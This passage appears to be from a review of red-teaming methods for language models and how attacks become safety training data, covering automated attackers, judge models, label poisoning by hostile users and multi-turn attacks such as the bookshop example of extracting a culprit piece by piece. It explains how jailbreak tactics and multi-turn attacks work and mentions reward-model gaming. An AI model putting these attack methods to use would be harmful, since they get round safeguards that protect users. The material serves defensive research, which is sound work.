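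*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), which draws on work at Microsoft, argues that some judgements still need a person. A tester may have to decide whether a reply would make someone uncomfortable, or whether it means something different in another culture. These judgements determine which conversations become training examples of failure.

### How instructions shape the data

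Ganguli and colleagues let workers choose their own subjects, to encourage creativity. They acknowledge that workers might have tried attacks involving code if the instructions had mentioned it. Other projects name a single risk, give worked examples or define harm in detail. Feffer and colleagues tested whether such differences matter.

Researchers took five sets of instructions from real exercises, including the ones for BAD and for Anthropic's collection. A language model rewrote each set to name one of three kinds of harm at one of three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then wrote 100 attacks from each version, and a standard program refined them against each of five target models. A judge model decided which attacks had succeeded.

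Naming the harm more precisely had a small and uneven effect. Attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time when the instructions named only a broad kind of harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower category and 17.3% when they gave a specific case. For physical harm, more detail lowered the success rate, probably because the best-protected target refused requests for the most dangerous material. For psychological harm, the most detailed instructions worked best.

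Instructions with examples had a success rate of 21.7%, compared with 14.4% for those without. The rate was 15.1% for instructions that defined harm and 18.7% for those that did not. These comparisons rest on five original sets of instructions, which differed in many other ways, so the examples and definitions may not have caused the differences. Short and long instructions both did better than medium ones, but the researchers did not vary length independently either.

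The main findings held when a stronger model wrote the attacks, but people might respond quite differently. A definition that makes a language model more cautious could help a crowdworker understand the task, and an example could lead them to copy it instead of thinking of something new. Attack success rate also doesn't measure variety, so a high rate could come from many copies of one example, which would make poor training data.

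### When annotators disagree

People often disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers rate each of 1,000 attacks from 0 to 4 and compared their ratings with the attacker's. They measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. Kappa was 0.32 on the five-point scale and 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to yes or no. It rose to 0.55 when they also left out the ratings of the attackers, who may judge their own work by a different standard.

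Annotators' agreement on BAD was similar. Krippendorff's alpha, a comparable measure, was 0.53 for whether a message was offensive and 0.41 for the kind of offence. Some of the classifier's apparent errors on BAD therefore probably involve messages that careful people would disagree about.

A majority vote produces a single label but can hide important disagreement. Suppose two of three annotators find a joke about a religion harmless, and the third, who belongs to that religion, finds it insulting. The majority vote labels the joke safe, and the classifier learns to pass similar jokes. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss offence to minority groups in this way. Their annotators were all English speakers in the United States, so adding more people from the same group would make the labels more consistent without correcting this bias.

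### Learning from hostile users

Crowdworkers are paid to attack a bot and then label the result honestly. A deployed chatbot can collect far more conversations from the public for free, but some users will deliberately give false feedback. In *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) studied how much false feedback harms a safety classifier and how developers can limit the harm.

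One study gave each of its imaginary users about ten reliably labelled messages from Dinan and colleagues' collections. Half the users labelled their messages honestly. In the main experiment, the other half reversed 80% of their labels, so about 40% of all labels were wrong. The error rate of a classifier trained on these messages, averaged over safe and offensive messages, rose from 4% to 31%.

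In the simplest defence, the developer divides the data into several parts and predicts the labels in each part with a model trained on the others. The developer then removes every message whose given label disagrees with the prediction. In a stronger version, the developer also counts disagreements by user, discards everything from users whose labels disagree too often, and removes only the suspicious messages from everyone else. If a user labels eight insults out of ten as friendly, the model may miss some of the insults, but it will probably recognise enough to make the user's whole record suspect.

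The table gives the classifier's error rates under different kinds of hostile behaviour. The perfect filter removes exactly the mislabelled messages, which is possible only because the researchers created the errors themselves.

| What the hostile half does | No filter | Filter by message | Filter by user and message | Perfect filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (all users honest) | 4% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
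| Reverses most labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Calls everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Sends only subtle offensive messages and calls them safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Filtering by user works well in the second and third rows because hostile users tend to repeat their behaviour. Discarding users without also checking individual messages was much less effective, with an error rate of 23% when users reversed most of their labels. This method threw away correct labels from users who misbehaved only some of the time and kept false labels from users who stayed under the limit for removal.

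In the last row, using either filter was worse than using none. The data contained no correctly labelled examples of subtle offence, so nothing in it contradicted the false labels. Only 29% of the messages the first filter flagged were mislabelled, and it caught only 12% of all mislabelled messages. A developer would need some trustworthy examples of subtle attacks to avoid this problem, and paid attackers can supply them.

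These experiments used only 200 training messages at a time, to make the task difficult, and their hostile users followed simple rules. The researchers also studied real conversations with BlenderBot 3, a chatbot Meta had opened to the public. Crowdworkers judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality and 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, to be rude or inappropriate. On a labelled sample of 527 messages, judging each one together with the same user's other messages identified the poor ones more accurately than judging it alone. But these users had not supplied safety labels, so the test doesn't show how often real people give false feedback or whether filtering out those who do would produce a better classifier.

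### Harm to the people who do the work

Crowdworkers who attack a chatbot try to produce material that most people would rather avoid, and reviewers then have to read it. Ganguli and colleagues warned the attackers in advance and encouraged them to choose subjects they could tolerate. Reviewers saw a preview of each conversation and could skip it. They could also talk to each other and to the researchers in a group chat.

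In an optional survey offered after ten tasks, reviewers generally reported few negative emotions, and some described the work as fun. But anyone who found the material upsetting and stopped before the tenth task would not have received the survey. The results are also weak evidence about people who do this work full time for months.

*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) argues that red teaming carries distinct mental health risks because testers draw on their own experiences and identities to think of attacks. A tester who knows which insults hurt people like her can find failures others would miss, but she has to imagine those insults and then read the bot's version of them. The paper concludes that employers have a duty to protect testers from lasting psychological harm. It also looks for measures testers can take themselves, since institutions are slow to change.

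Using software to write the attacks reduces people's exposure to disturbing text but does not end it. Feffer and colleagues used no human attackers, but they still found accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm when they read a sample of the results.

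## How do language models write attacks for training?

Anthropic's crowdworkers took months to write their attacks, but a language model can write far more in a single run. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had a model write 500,000 questions to test a chatbot. Most of the questions drew no offensive reply, and there were too many replies for people to read. Researchers who use a model to write attacks therefore also need ways to identify the successful ones and keep the attacks varied.

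### From a topic to a training example

The process starts with seeds, which are topics or forbidden requests stated plainly. For the bookshop assistant, a seed might be "reveal the culprit". An attacking model rewrites the seed in a less obvious form, and the model under test replies. A judge model checks whether the reply gave away the culprit. Software then removes near-duplicate attacks, and the developers pair each remaining attack with the reply the model should learn to give.

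Seed requests often come from earlier collections. *MTSA* (2025), a method for training models against multi-turn attacks, gathered 3,740 harmful requests from five public datasets and kept 2,073 of them. People wrote two of the datasets, and machines generated the other three.

When the attacking model rewrites a request, the request can lose its original purpose. If "reveal the culprit" becomes a question about the customer's favourite detective, a friendly answer is not a failure. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes two filters, one that removes attacks that have drifted off the subject and one that removes attacks that have become harmless. With both filters, finding a successful attack on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, took an average of 2.46 attempts, compared with 3.64 without them.

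### One model tests another

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model. Gopher also wrote the attacks, which were all questions that could open a conversation. A smaller classifier trained on the BAD conversations judged the chatbot's replies.

In the simplest version, the researchers only asked Gopher for a list of questions to ask someone. They then tried to make the questions more effective by including earlier successful questions in the prompt, fine-tuning Gopher on those questions, and using reinforcement learning with the judge's score as the reward. The table compares the results with opening questions that people wrote for BAD.

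| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower means more varied) | Distinct three-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Request with earlier successes | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuning on successes | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, medium penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
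| Reinforcement learning, weak penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

The penalty discouraged the attacking model from moving far from the way it wrote before reinforcement learning. With the weakest penalty, more than 40% of questions drew an offensive reply, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned to repeatedly ask the chatbot what it would do if nobody could see it, because that question drew bad answers.

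The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who had written their questions for other chatbots and so had no chance to adapt to this one. The experiment also used only their opening messages.

Perez and colleagues used the failures to suggest repairs, such as deleting an offensive joke that appeared 546 times in the chatbot's training text, but they did not retrain the chatbot. For some kinds of failure, they could replace the judge model with an exact rule. To detect copying, for example, a program searched for replies that shared 13 consecutive words with the training text, and found 1,709.

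### Why rewarding success alone produces repetition

Let p(x) be the probability that the attacking model writes attack x, and r(x) the average reward for that attack. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise the expected reward:

$$J(p) = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x)$$

Suppose there are only three possible attacks, which succeed 60%, 50% and 40% of the time, and each success earns one point. An attacker that uses them equally often has an expected reward of 0.5, while one that always uses the first has an expected reward of 0.6, the highest possible. The attacker gets no extra reward for finding the other two weaknesses, although a developer would want training data on all three.

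Giving an attacking model varied requests does not necessarily make its attacks varied. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker against a fixed target and gave the attacker many different requests to disguise. It still used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, often turning unrelated requests into questions about disinformation campaigns. When the target also kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

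A more direct remedy is to reward novelty. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) adds a reward for attacks that differ from earlier ones, so the reward for an attack falls each time the model repeats it. However, *DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that rewards based on earlier attacks encourage variety at first but become less effective during training.

OpenAI's *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method that first generates a varied list of goals, then uses reinforcement learning to train an attacker to achieve each goal it is given. The attacker also sees its past attempts and earns a reward for changing the style of its attacks. The researchers report more variety with little loss of success.

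### How researchers measure variety

Self-BLEU measures how much the attacks in a collection overlap in wording. It compares them using BLEU, a machine translation score that is higher when two texts share more short sequences of words. "Who is the murderer?" and "Tell me which character committed the crime" share almost no words, so they would count as varied under self-BLEU, although they are the same attack.

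Embedding distance handles this better. An embedding model converts each attack into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings usually get similar lists. But the lists also depend on subject matter. If two customers each ask the assistant to check a quiz about a different novel, they are using the same tactic, but their messages may be far apart because the plots differ.

Researchers can instead count distinct tactics, such as role play or a false claim of authority. This measure comes closest to what a developer wants to know, but someone has to decide which tactics to treat as different, and a language model usually does the labelling.

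*WildTeaming at Scale* combines variety and success in one measure. The attacker gets 30 tries at each forbidden request. The researchers record how often it finds at least one successful attack, at least two different ones, and so on up to five, then average the five rates:

$$\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{\times 5} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathrm{ASR}_{30}^{@i}$$

Attacks count as different if their embedding similarity is below 0.75. A program that always finds one attack but never a second would score (100 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 5 = 20%. AutoDAN, which edits human-written attacks, scored between 19.4% and 20.0% on four open models, even though it found at least one successful attack for about 90% of requests.

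The measures can rank programs differently, so a developer who looks only at the tactic count may choose the more repetitive one. On Vicuna-7B, AutoDAN's successful attacks were nearly identical, with an average embedding similarity of 0.97, but they contained 36 distinct tactics. PAIR, in which a language model repeatedly revises its attacks, produced much more varied messages with only 27 tactics. Perhaps AutoDAN's attacks all contained much the same long list of tactics.

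### Retraining attacker and target in turns

*MART* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) used generated attacks to retrain the target and also retrained the attacker after each round. Both models began as copies of a version of Meta's language model LLaMA-65B fine-tuned on a few thousand ordinary conversations. People wrote about 2,400 seed attacks, roughly 1,700 for training and the rest for testing.

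In each round, the attacker received an attack that had worked in the previous round and wrote a similar one. Two reward models scored the target's reply, one for safety and one for helpfulness. If the safety score was low, the attack went into the attacker's training data. If both scores were high, the attack and the reply went into the target's training data. The target therefore learned mainly from its own good replies, and only indirectly from the attacks that had succeeded.

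The helpfulness score kept curt refusals out of the training data. One refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers left it out. They kept a reply that scored 0.91 for safety and 0.85 for helpfulness. It declined to help with tax evasion and then suggested questions about legal ways to save.

New attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time in the first round, 31.9% in the second, 20.3% in the third and 10.2% in the fourth. The researchers stopped there because further rounds would have yielded too little useful data. The success rate may have fallen because the target had become more robust, but the attacker only wrote variations on earlier attacks and may also have run out of new ones.

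### Keeping an attack for every risk and style

In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) built variety into the search for attacks by using a grid with ten kinds of risk, such as fraud, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one attack.

At each step, a program picks an attack from the grid and chooses a different cell, favouring cells whose current attacks are weak. A language model rewrites the attack to fit the new cell's risk and style. The target model replies to both the new attack and the one already in that cell, a judge model decides which reply is less safe, and the program keeps the attack that produced it. An attack about fraud can become the starting point for one about violence. Rewriting attacks across cells worked better than writing each one from scratch or revising attacks only within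 their own cells.

The judge compares replies instead of scoring them because scores have a maximum. Once an attack reaches the maximum, the program can't detect a better one.

A grid alone does not guarantee variety, since the same text could fill many cells with only small changes. The researchers therefore rejected any new attack whose wording was too close to that of the attack it came from, which removed about 24% of them. Removing this filter raised the success rate from 92% to 99%, but it also raised self-BLEU (here on a scale from 0 to 1) from 0.42 to 0.79.

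Each run produces at most 100 attacks, so Samvelyan and colleagues ran the search 15 times to obtain 1,500. *RainbowPlus* (2025) can produce more per run because each cell keeps every attack that passes a quality threshold.

### Recombining what real users tried

Rainbow Teaming's designers came up with the ten styles in its grid. *WildTeaming at Scale* instead looked for tactics in two public collections of conversations between chatbots and ordinary users who had not been asked to attack them. The researchers selected about 16,850 messages that a moderation tool had flagged and that drew a harmful reply from a lightly trained model.

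The researchers read about 200 of the messages and defined 35 tactics. GPT-4 then went through the whole set, separating each message's underlying request from its tactics and describing any new tactics. It found 105,438 examples of tactics, which the researchers grouped by meaning into 5,688 clusters. The tactics included putting a content warning before the forbidden material and presenting a harmful request as a joke.

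A language model writes an attack by applying two to seven tactics to a plain harmful request. A program picks the tactics at random from a list of thousands, so the model does not have to generate varied tactics itself.

The researchers used this method to build WildJailbreak, the dataset from which Gupta and colleagues later took their attacks. It contains 82,728 disguised harmful requests, 50,050 plain ones, and harmless look-alikes for both. GPT-3.5 wrote a refusal for each plain harmful request, and the researchers reused that refusal for the disguised versions.

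### What retraining achieved

| | MART | Rainbow Teaming | WildTeaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model retrained | LLaMA-65B | Llama 2-chat 7B | Llama 2 7B |
| Attacks used in training | 1,700 human seeds and four rounds of generated attacks | 1,200 | 50,000 disguised and 50,000 plain harmful requests |
| Success of held-out attacks from the same collection | 31.4% → 4.8% | 92% → 0.3% | 71.0% → 1.7% |
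| Success of other attacks | 26.7% → 6.9% (Anthropic's collection) | 92% → 39% (new search) | 66.0% → 14.0% (human-written templates) |
| Judge | Reward model, with a separate human check | GPT-4, compared with people on 100 replies | Classifier from the HarmBench benchmark |

The columns differ in their models, tests and judges, so they cannot be compared to find the best method. Within each column, though, attack success fell less on the other attacks than on the held-out ones. The contrast is greatest for Rainbow Teaming. Its 300 held-out attacks came from the same kind of search against the original model, and almost none worked after training. But a new search against the retrained model filled 39% of the grid with successful attacks. The researchers expected further rounds of searching and training to lower that figure, but did not test this.

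WildTeaming's improvement looks larger than it otherwise would because the comparison model was trained on 300,000 general examples from which the researchers had removed every refusal. Against a model trained on the original examples, including the refusals, 60.4% of the held-out attacks succeeded.

Training only on disguised requests and their look-alikes did not fully protect the model against plain ones. It complied with 20.8% of HarmBench's direct harmful requests, compared with 3.1% when the training data also included plain requests. The amount of data also mattered. Adding 2,000 examples helped considerably, but it took up to 60,000, mixed with 150,000 general examples, for the model to respond properly more than 95% of the time.

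### When the judge is wrong

Suppose an attacking model writes 10,000 attacks and 200 of them (2%) succeed. A judge that catches 90% of the successes and wrongly flags 5% of the failures will report 180 real successes and 490 false ones. About 73% of the 670 reported successes are then false, and the reported success rate is 6.7% instead of 2%, even though the judge classifies almost 95% of the replies correctly.

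With a stronger attacker that succeeded half the time, the same judge would flag 4,500 true successes and 250 false ones, so only about 5% of the attacks it flagged would be false alarms. False alarms therefore become a bigger problem as training makes the target more robust. Perez and colleagues' simplest method found 18,444 apparent failures among 500,000 replies, and a false-alarm rate of 2% would have accounted for about 10,000 of them.

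Real judges can raise more false alarms than this. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept speech, people labelled 500 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge missed only 3 of 186 unsafe replies but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. It often flagged harmless replies because the topic was dangerous. If a developer pairs such a conversation with a refusal in the training data, the target will learn to refuse a request it had handled well.

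Other judges miss harmful replies. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise a judge's miss rate on harmful replies by up to 24 percentage points. Some judges labeled as safe every harmful reply that was altered specifically to fool them. In a system like MART, this kind of error could put a harmful reply into the target model's training data as an example to imitate.

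A judge can also learn an accidental pattern in its training data. In BAD, people always sent the odd-numbered messages, which were more often offensive than the bots' replies, and Perez and colleagues' classifier learned to associate those positions with offence. When they moved each generated question to an even-numbered position by putting "Hello" before it, the share of questions that the classifier labelled offensive fell by more than two-thirds.

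The most pessimistic audit, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), used 6,442 human-verified samples and found that automatic judges did only slightly better than chance on average and substantially overestimated attack success. In *Rainbow Teaming*, Samvelyan and colleagues had found much better agreement, with GPT-4 agreeing with people on 81% of 100 replies, almost as often as people agreed with each other (83%). The results probably differ because the studies used different mixtures of attacks, target models and replies, so a judge's accuracy on one mixture may be a poor guide to its accuracy on another. Even within *Rainbow Teaming*, the automatic judge accepted every attack in a test involving cyberattacks, while human experts accepted between 80% and 94%, depending on the target model.

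Searching for successful attacks makes judge errors worse, because the search keeps whatever the judge counts as a success. If the judge mistakes a certain kind of harmless reply for a harmful one, an attacker trained on its verdicts will learn to elicit more of those replies. Training the target on the judge's scores creates a similar risk. In *MART*, the success rate of held-out attacks fell from 31.4% before training to 4.8% afterwards (an 85% drop) when measured by the reward model, but only from 17.2% to 8.0% (about 54%) when measured by human annotators. The target may have learned to give replies that the reward model rated safe but people did not. But the reward model also gave lower rates than people did for ChatGPT and GPT-4, so it may simply have missed subtler failures.

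A second judge can remove many false alarms. If two judges had the error rates in the invented example and made their mistakes independently, both would flag 162 true successes and about 25 false ones, so false alarms would fall from 73% to 13% of the flagged successes. In practice the benefit will be smaller, since an alarming topic may mislead both judges. Liu and colleagues trained models with one judge and tested them with others, and the improvements remained, which is good evidence that the models had not merely learned one judge's quirks.

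### Reused attacks and other languages

Later projects often build on existing attack data. Liu and colleagues, for example, used 26,000 plain requests from WildJailbreak as seeds. This saves work, but GPT-4 wrote those requests, and any topic it left out may also be missing from the projects that reuse them.

Attacks found on a model that is easy to attack may also be of little use for training a more robust one, even in large numbers. In Samvelyan and colleagues' tests, attacks found on Vicuna-7B succeeded only 3% of the time against Llama 2-chat 7B, which was harder to attack. Attacks found on Llama 2-chat succeeded 67% of the time against Vicuna.

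Language coverage is another likely gap. In *Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs*, Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues at Amazon (2025) automated whole conversations in several languages. They found up to 195% more safety failures in non-English conversations than with the standard method of sending single messages in English. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the number of messages also changed. But it suggests that a developer who trains and tests only on single English messages could overlook most of a model's failures.

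### Cost and coverage compared with people

Organising human attackers is slow and expensive. Ge and colleagues note that Meta used more than 350 people over several months to attack Llama 2-Chat while developing it. Their own method needed people only to write the 2,400 seeds and check some of the results. However, human annotators found that the retrained model gave unsafe replies to 8.0% of the held-out attacks, compared with 4.2% for Llama 2-Chat.

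Automated attacks vary greatly in the number of attempts and the computing time they need. WildTeaming needed fewer than three attempts per successful attack on four small or medium-sized open models, and 8.6 on GPT-4. GCG, a program that computes a string of characters to add to a request, would have taken about 15 hours on a powerful processor to produce 30 candidates for a single request. Its strings are usually gibberish, and in Ge and colleagues' experiments they lost much of their effect after one round of safety training.

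People and models also find different failures. In Perez and colleagues' comparison, about 36% of the human-written questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those Gopher wrote using its simplest method. Gopher's questions were therefore better at showing how the chatbot could fail in a polite conversation. Of the 100 phrases in its questions that most often led to offensive replies, 35 never appeared in people's messages in BAD. This may be partly because Gopher wrote several times as many questions as BAD has messages.

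Ordinary users may be a better source of tactics than paid attackers. *WildTeaming at Scale* found an average of 6.3 tactics per message in its user conversations, compared with 1.8 in a sample of 500 messages from Anthropic's collection. The comparison favors the user messages, however, because the researchers had selected those that drew a harmful reply.

People still have to tell automated methods what to look for. If a grid had no row for harmful code, the search would miss it, just as Anthropic's crowdworkers did. Once someone notices the gap, a program can fill it quickly. Samvelyan and colleagues replaced the risks in their grid with ten categories of cyberattack tactics, and the same search found attacks for all ten.

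## How are attacks spread over several turns turned into training data?

Most of the model-written attacks described so far were single messages. In a multi-turn attack, a person asks for something forbidden in pieces, and each message may look harmless. The model's own replies also become part of the text it continues from, so revealing a little makes it more likely to reveal the rest. Crowdworkers in Dinan and colleagues' 2019 study had already used context to insult people with words that were harmless outside the conversation.

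In *MUSE*, Yan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested five models with requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of forbidden requests. Direct requests succeeded 3.1% of the time on average. When a program planned a conversation around each request, the rate was 37.8%. *MultiBreak* (2026) also reports more successes from conversations than from single messages with the same harmful goals, but a different program wrote the single messages, which may account for some of the gap.

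Attacks spread over several turns have an advantage partly because they get more chances. *TRACE* points out that if a model's probability of failing is at least p at every turn, its probability of failing at least once in T turns is at least 1 − (1 − p)^T. A 5% risk per turn becomes a risk of about 40% over ten turns, even if no message builds on another.

### Three ways to record one conversation

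Suppose the bookshop assistant must never reveal a culprit, and a customer asks it who the main characters in a detective novel are. It lists a gardener, a vicar, a widow and a doctor. She says she is drawing a poster for her reading group and asks what the characters look like, and it describes them. Then she asks which of them should be smiling, and it picks the gardener and the vicar, because they turn out to be innocent. She asks for a colour scheme, and it suggests green and gold. Finally, she asks which of the other two should wear handcuffs, and it says the doctor.

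A developer could correct only the last reply. The training example would contain everything up to the question about handcuffs, followed by a better answer, such as leaving the handcuffs on a table. This teaches the model to stop even after three helpful replies and a mistake, but it doesn't teach the model to avoid the mistake, which had already halved the list of suspects.

Correcting the first reply that went wrong teaches the model to stop sooner. The example would end with the question about smiling, and the target reply might give all four characters the same shifty look. But someone has to notice that the conversation first went wrong there, which is harder than noticing a reply that names a culprit. The model also gets no practice at recovering from a mistake, because the corrected conversation doesn't contain one.

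Training on every model turn uses all five replies, with the two bad ones corrected. The good replies show the model that descriptions and colour schemes are fine, but most of the training then goes into things it already does well. The corrected conversation also no longer makes sense, because the customer can't ask about "the other two" once the assistant has given everyone a shifty look. The developer must either leave the original mistake in the history when training on the last reply, or generate a new conversation from the third turn onwards.

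### Finding the turns that matter

In *Not All Turns Matter*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) looked for the turns that made attacks succeed. They removed one earlier message and its reply from a successful attack, kept the final message, and had the model answer it again. If the new answer was safe, they counted the removed turn as critical. In the poster attack, the question about smiling would probably count as critical, but the one about colours would not.

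By this test, 47.1% of the earlier turns in successful attacks were critical. A model's replies vary from run to run, though, so some turns will have looked critical by chance.

He and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on pairs of better and worse replies. They drew the pairs from both the critical earlier turns and the final harmful ones, and wrote a different kind of correction for each. Training cut the average success rate of three multi-turn attacks from 62.2% to 9.0%. (The paper gives the starting average as 58.6%, which does not match its own three figures.) A version trained without the critical earlier turns reached 9.6%, a difference of about three conversations in 477, so correcting the final replies evidently produced nearly all of the improvement.

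Yan and colleagues got a larger benefit from training on earlier turns. Their program explored many continuations of each conversation and measured a turn's risk as the share of continuations from it that ended in a successful attack. If seven of ten succeeded, the turn had a risk of 0.7. The training data included turns above a chosen risk as well as the final failures, and the model itself rewrote the bad replies.

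They compared the result, MUSE-D, with standard direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. On Qwen2.5-7B, an attack called ActorAttack succeeded 57.0% of the time before training, 38.5% after DPO and 14.5% after MUSE-D. The difference was much smaller for the other attacks and models, and MUSE-D scored slightly lower than DPO for conversation quality on all three models.

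### Crediting a reply for what happens later

A reply can also be dangerous because of where it leads. *MTSA* tries to measure this by letting the conversation continue.

The researchers first trained an attacking model, starting from the small open model Zephyr-7B-beta. They sorted known multi-turn attacks into four types: disguising a request as its opposite, dividing it into parts, role play, and mixtures of these. They wrote a few examples and used a model to generate more, which gave them 400 conversations. Each message in these examples was preceded by reasoning about the state of the conversation and what to try next. They trained the attacker on the 100 least similar conversations, because in a trial this selection gave the best combination of harmfulness and variety. An attacker trained without the written reasoning was noticeably weaker.

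The attacker and the target model then improved together over three rounds. In each round, the researchers sampled 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts, and the attacker had up to five turns to reach each goal. At first the target failed often, so they used a safety instruction to get better versions of its replies. In later rounds, they sampled several replies from the target and chose among them. A reward model scored the target for safety and helpfulness together. The researchers rewarded the attacker for drawing unsafe replies and for varying its attacks.

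To train the target on an early reply, the method takes two possible replies to the same conversation and continues the conversation from each one to the end. The scores of the two endings determine how much more probable the better reply should become:

$$L=\left[\frac{1}{\eta}\left(\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r\mid s)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(r'\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(r'\mid s)}\right)-(R-R')\right]^2$$

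Here, s is the conversation so far, r and r′ are the two replies, and R and R′ are the scores of their endings. π is the probability that the old or new version of the model gives a reply, and η controls how much the model can change in one round. In the paper, the square is only on the last bracket. This must be a mistake, because training could then lower the loss without limit by making the better reply less probable.

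In the poster conversation, r could be the reply that casts suspicion on everyone and r′ the one that clears the gardener and the vicar. Suppose the conversation after r ends well and scores 0.9, while the one after r′ ends with the doctor's arrest and scores 0.1. With η = 1, the target difference between the two logarithms is 0.8, so the odds of r over r′ should grow by a factor of e^0.8, or about 2.2. If the old model was half as likely to give r as r′, the new one should be about 1.1 times as likely to give r as r′.

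The weakness of this approach is that luck affects how a conversation ends. The assistant might clear two suspects and then happen to dodge the question about handcuffs, and the careless reply would get a good score.

These are the results after three rounds. The first three rows give the rate of harmful replies, so lower is better.

| Test | Zephyr-7B-beta | Llama 2-7B-chat |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by the final attacker | 74.5% → 23.5% | 50.5% → 24.0% |
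| CoSafe (multi-turn) | 41.2% → 18.8% | 39.4% → 15.4% |
| BeaverTails (single requests) | 24.5% → 11.5% | 21.5% → 10.4% |
| MT-Bench (conversation quality, out of 10) | 6.76 → 6.78 | 5.64 → 5.57 |
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 78.4% → 77.5% | 71.4% → 70.2% |

Safety improved on every test with little change in general ability, and training on conversations also made the model safer on single requests. The first row overstates the method's benefit because the target had trained against earlier versions of the same attacker.

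The researchers also trained Zephyr with MART, which uses single-message attacks. After three rounds, the model gave harmful replies on 26.8% of CoSafe conversations and 15.5% of BeaverTails requests, both higher than with the multi-turn method. But the two methods also use different rewards and losses, so the gap may have little to do with the number of turns.

It is unclear whether over-refusal rose or fell. The text reports a 5.62% increase, but a table shows Zephyr's score on a test of needless refusals falling from 0.283 to 0.231 (lower is better).

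### Thirty thousand planned conversations

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the attacker's work among several language models. For each forbidden request, a planner writes varied plans, each with a character to play, a setting and an outline of the conversation. An attacker writes the messages, and a judge model scores every reply on a scale from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance). When the score drops, another component revises the message, and when a plan runs out, the planner extends it.

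The researchers checked the judge, GPT-4o, against two classifiers. Its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's classifier 84.5% of the time, but those of the safety classifier LlamaGuard 3 only 69.1% of the time. The plans were more varied than ActorAttack's, with an average embedding distance of 0.70 compared with 0.28.

The XGuard-Train training set contains about 30,000 conversations, averaging 5.1 turns, generated from 10,000 plain harmful requests in WildJailbreak. Where an attack had succeeded, refusals replaced the harmful replies. An attack counted as successful once a reply scored 5, so most of the replacements probably come at the end of a conversation and leave less harmful replies earlier in it unchanged.

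Rahman and colleagues trained two models on 14,000 of the conversations mixed with general instruction data. They compared these models with some trained on the general data alone and others trained on SafeMTData, an earlier collection made with ActorAttack.

| Training data | X-Teaming success | ActorAttack success | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general only | 80.5% | 44.0% | 59% |
| with SafeMTData | 49.1% | 8.9% | 57% |
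| with XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 18.9% | 59% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, general only | 79.2% | 21.4% | 70% |
| with SafeMTData | 77.4% | 8.8% | 33% |
| with XGuard-Train | 40.9% | 18.2% | 63% |

The paper's text and table disagree on two of these figures. The text gives 49.1% and 22.6% for the Llama models, but the table gives 93.7% and 52.2%, which come from a stronger version of the attack with more plans, turns and revisions. The table lists these beside the 80.5% from the ordinary version, so it understates the improvement. It also shows that the stronger attack still succeeded against the XGuard-Train model about half the time.

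Each dataset worked best against the program that produced it. XGuard-Train gave better protection on average, perhaps because its attacks are more varied. But it is also about 20 times the size of SafeMTData, and the experiment can't separate the effects of variety and size. Qwen became worse at mathematics, which shows that safety data can affect abilities unrelated to safety.

### The same conversations, different training

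In *ShallowDefend*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained every method on the same multi-turn conversations so that differences in data would not affect the comparison. Half of the conversations were attacks of five known kinds. The rest were harmless conversations of similar form and length, so that neither form nor length would reveal which ones were attacks.

In the paper's own method, the model writes a short assessment of what the user wants, then a decision to comply or refuse, and then its reply. Reinforcement learning rewards only the final turn. Each conversation is already known to be harmful or harmless, and the model earns a point if its decision matches that label and it then writes a reply, so this version needs no judge model.

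The table shows the average share of safe replies on five sets of multi-turn attacks, and the refusal rate on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: safe | Llama-3.1-8B: needless refusals | Qwen3-8B: safe | Qwen3-8B: needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 59.9% | 10.0% | 46.1% | 7.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9% | 14.0% | 59.9% | 17.6% |
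| DPO | 69.4% | 10.4% | 80.2% | 26.0% |
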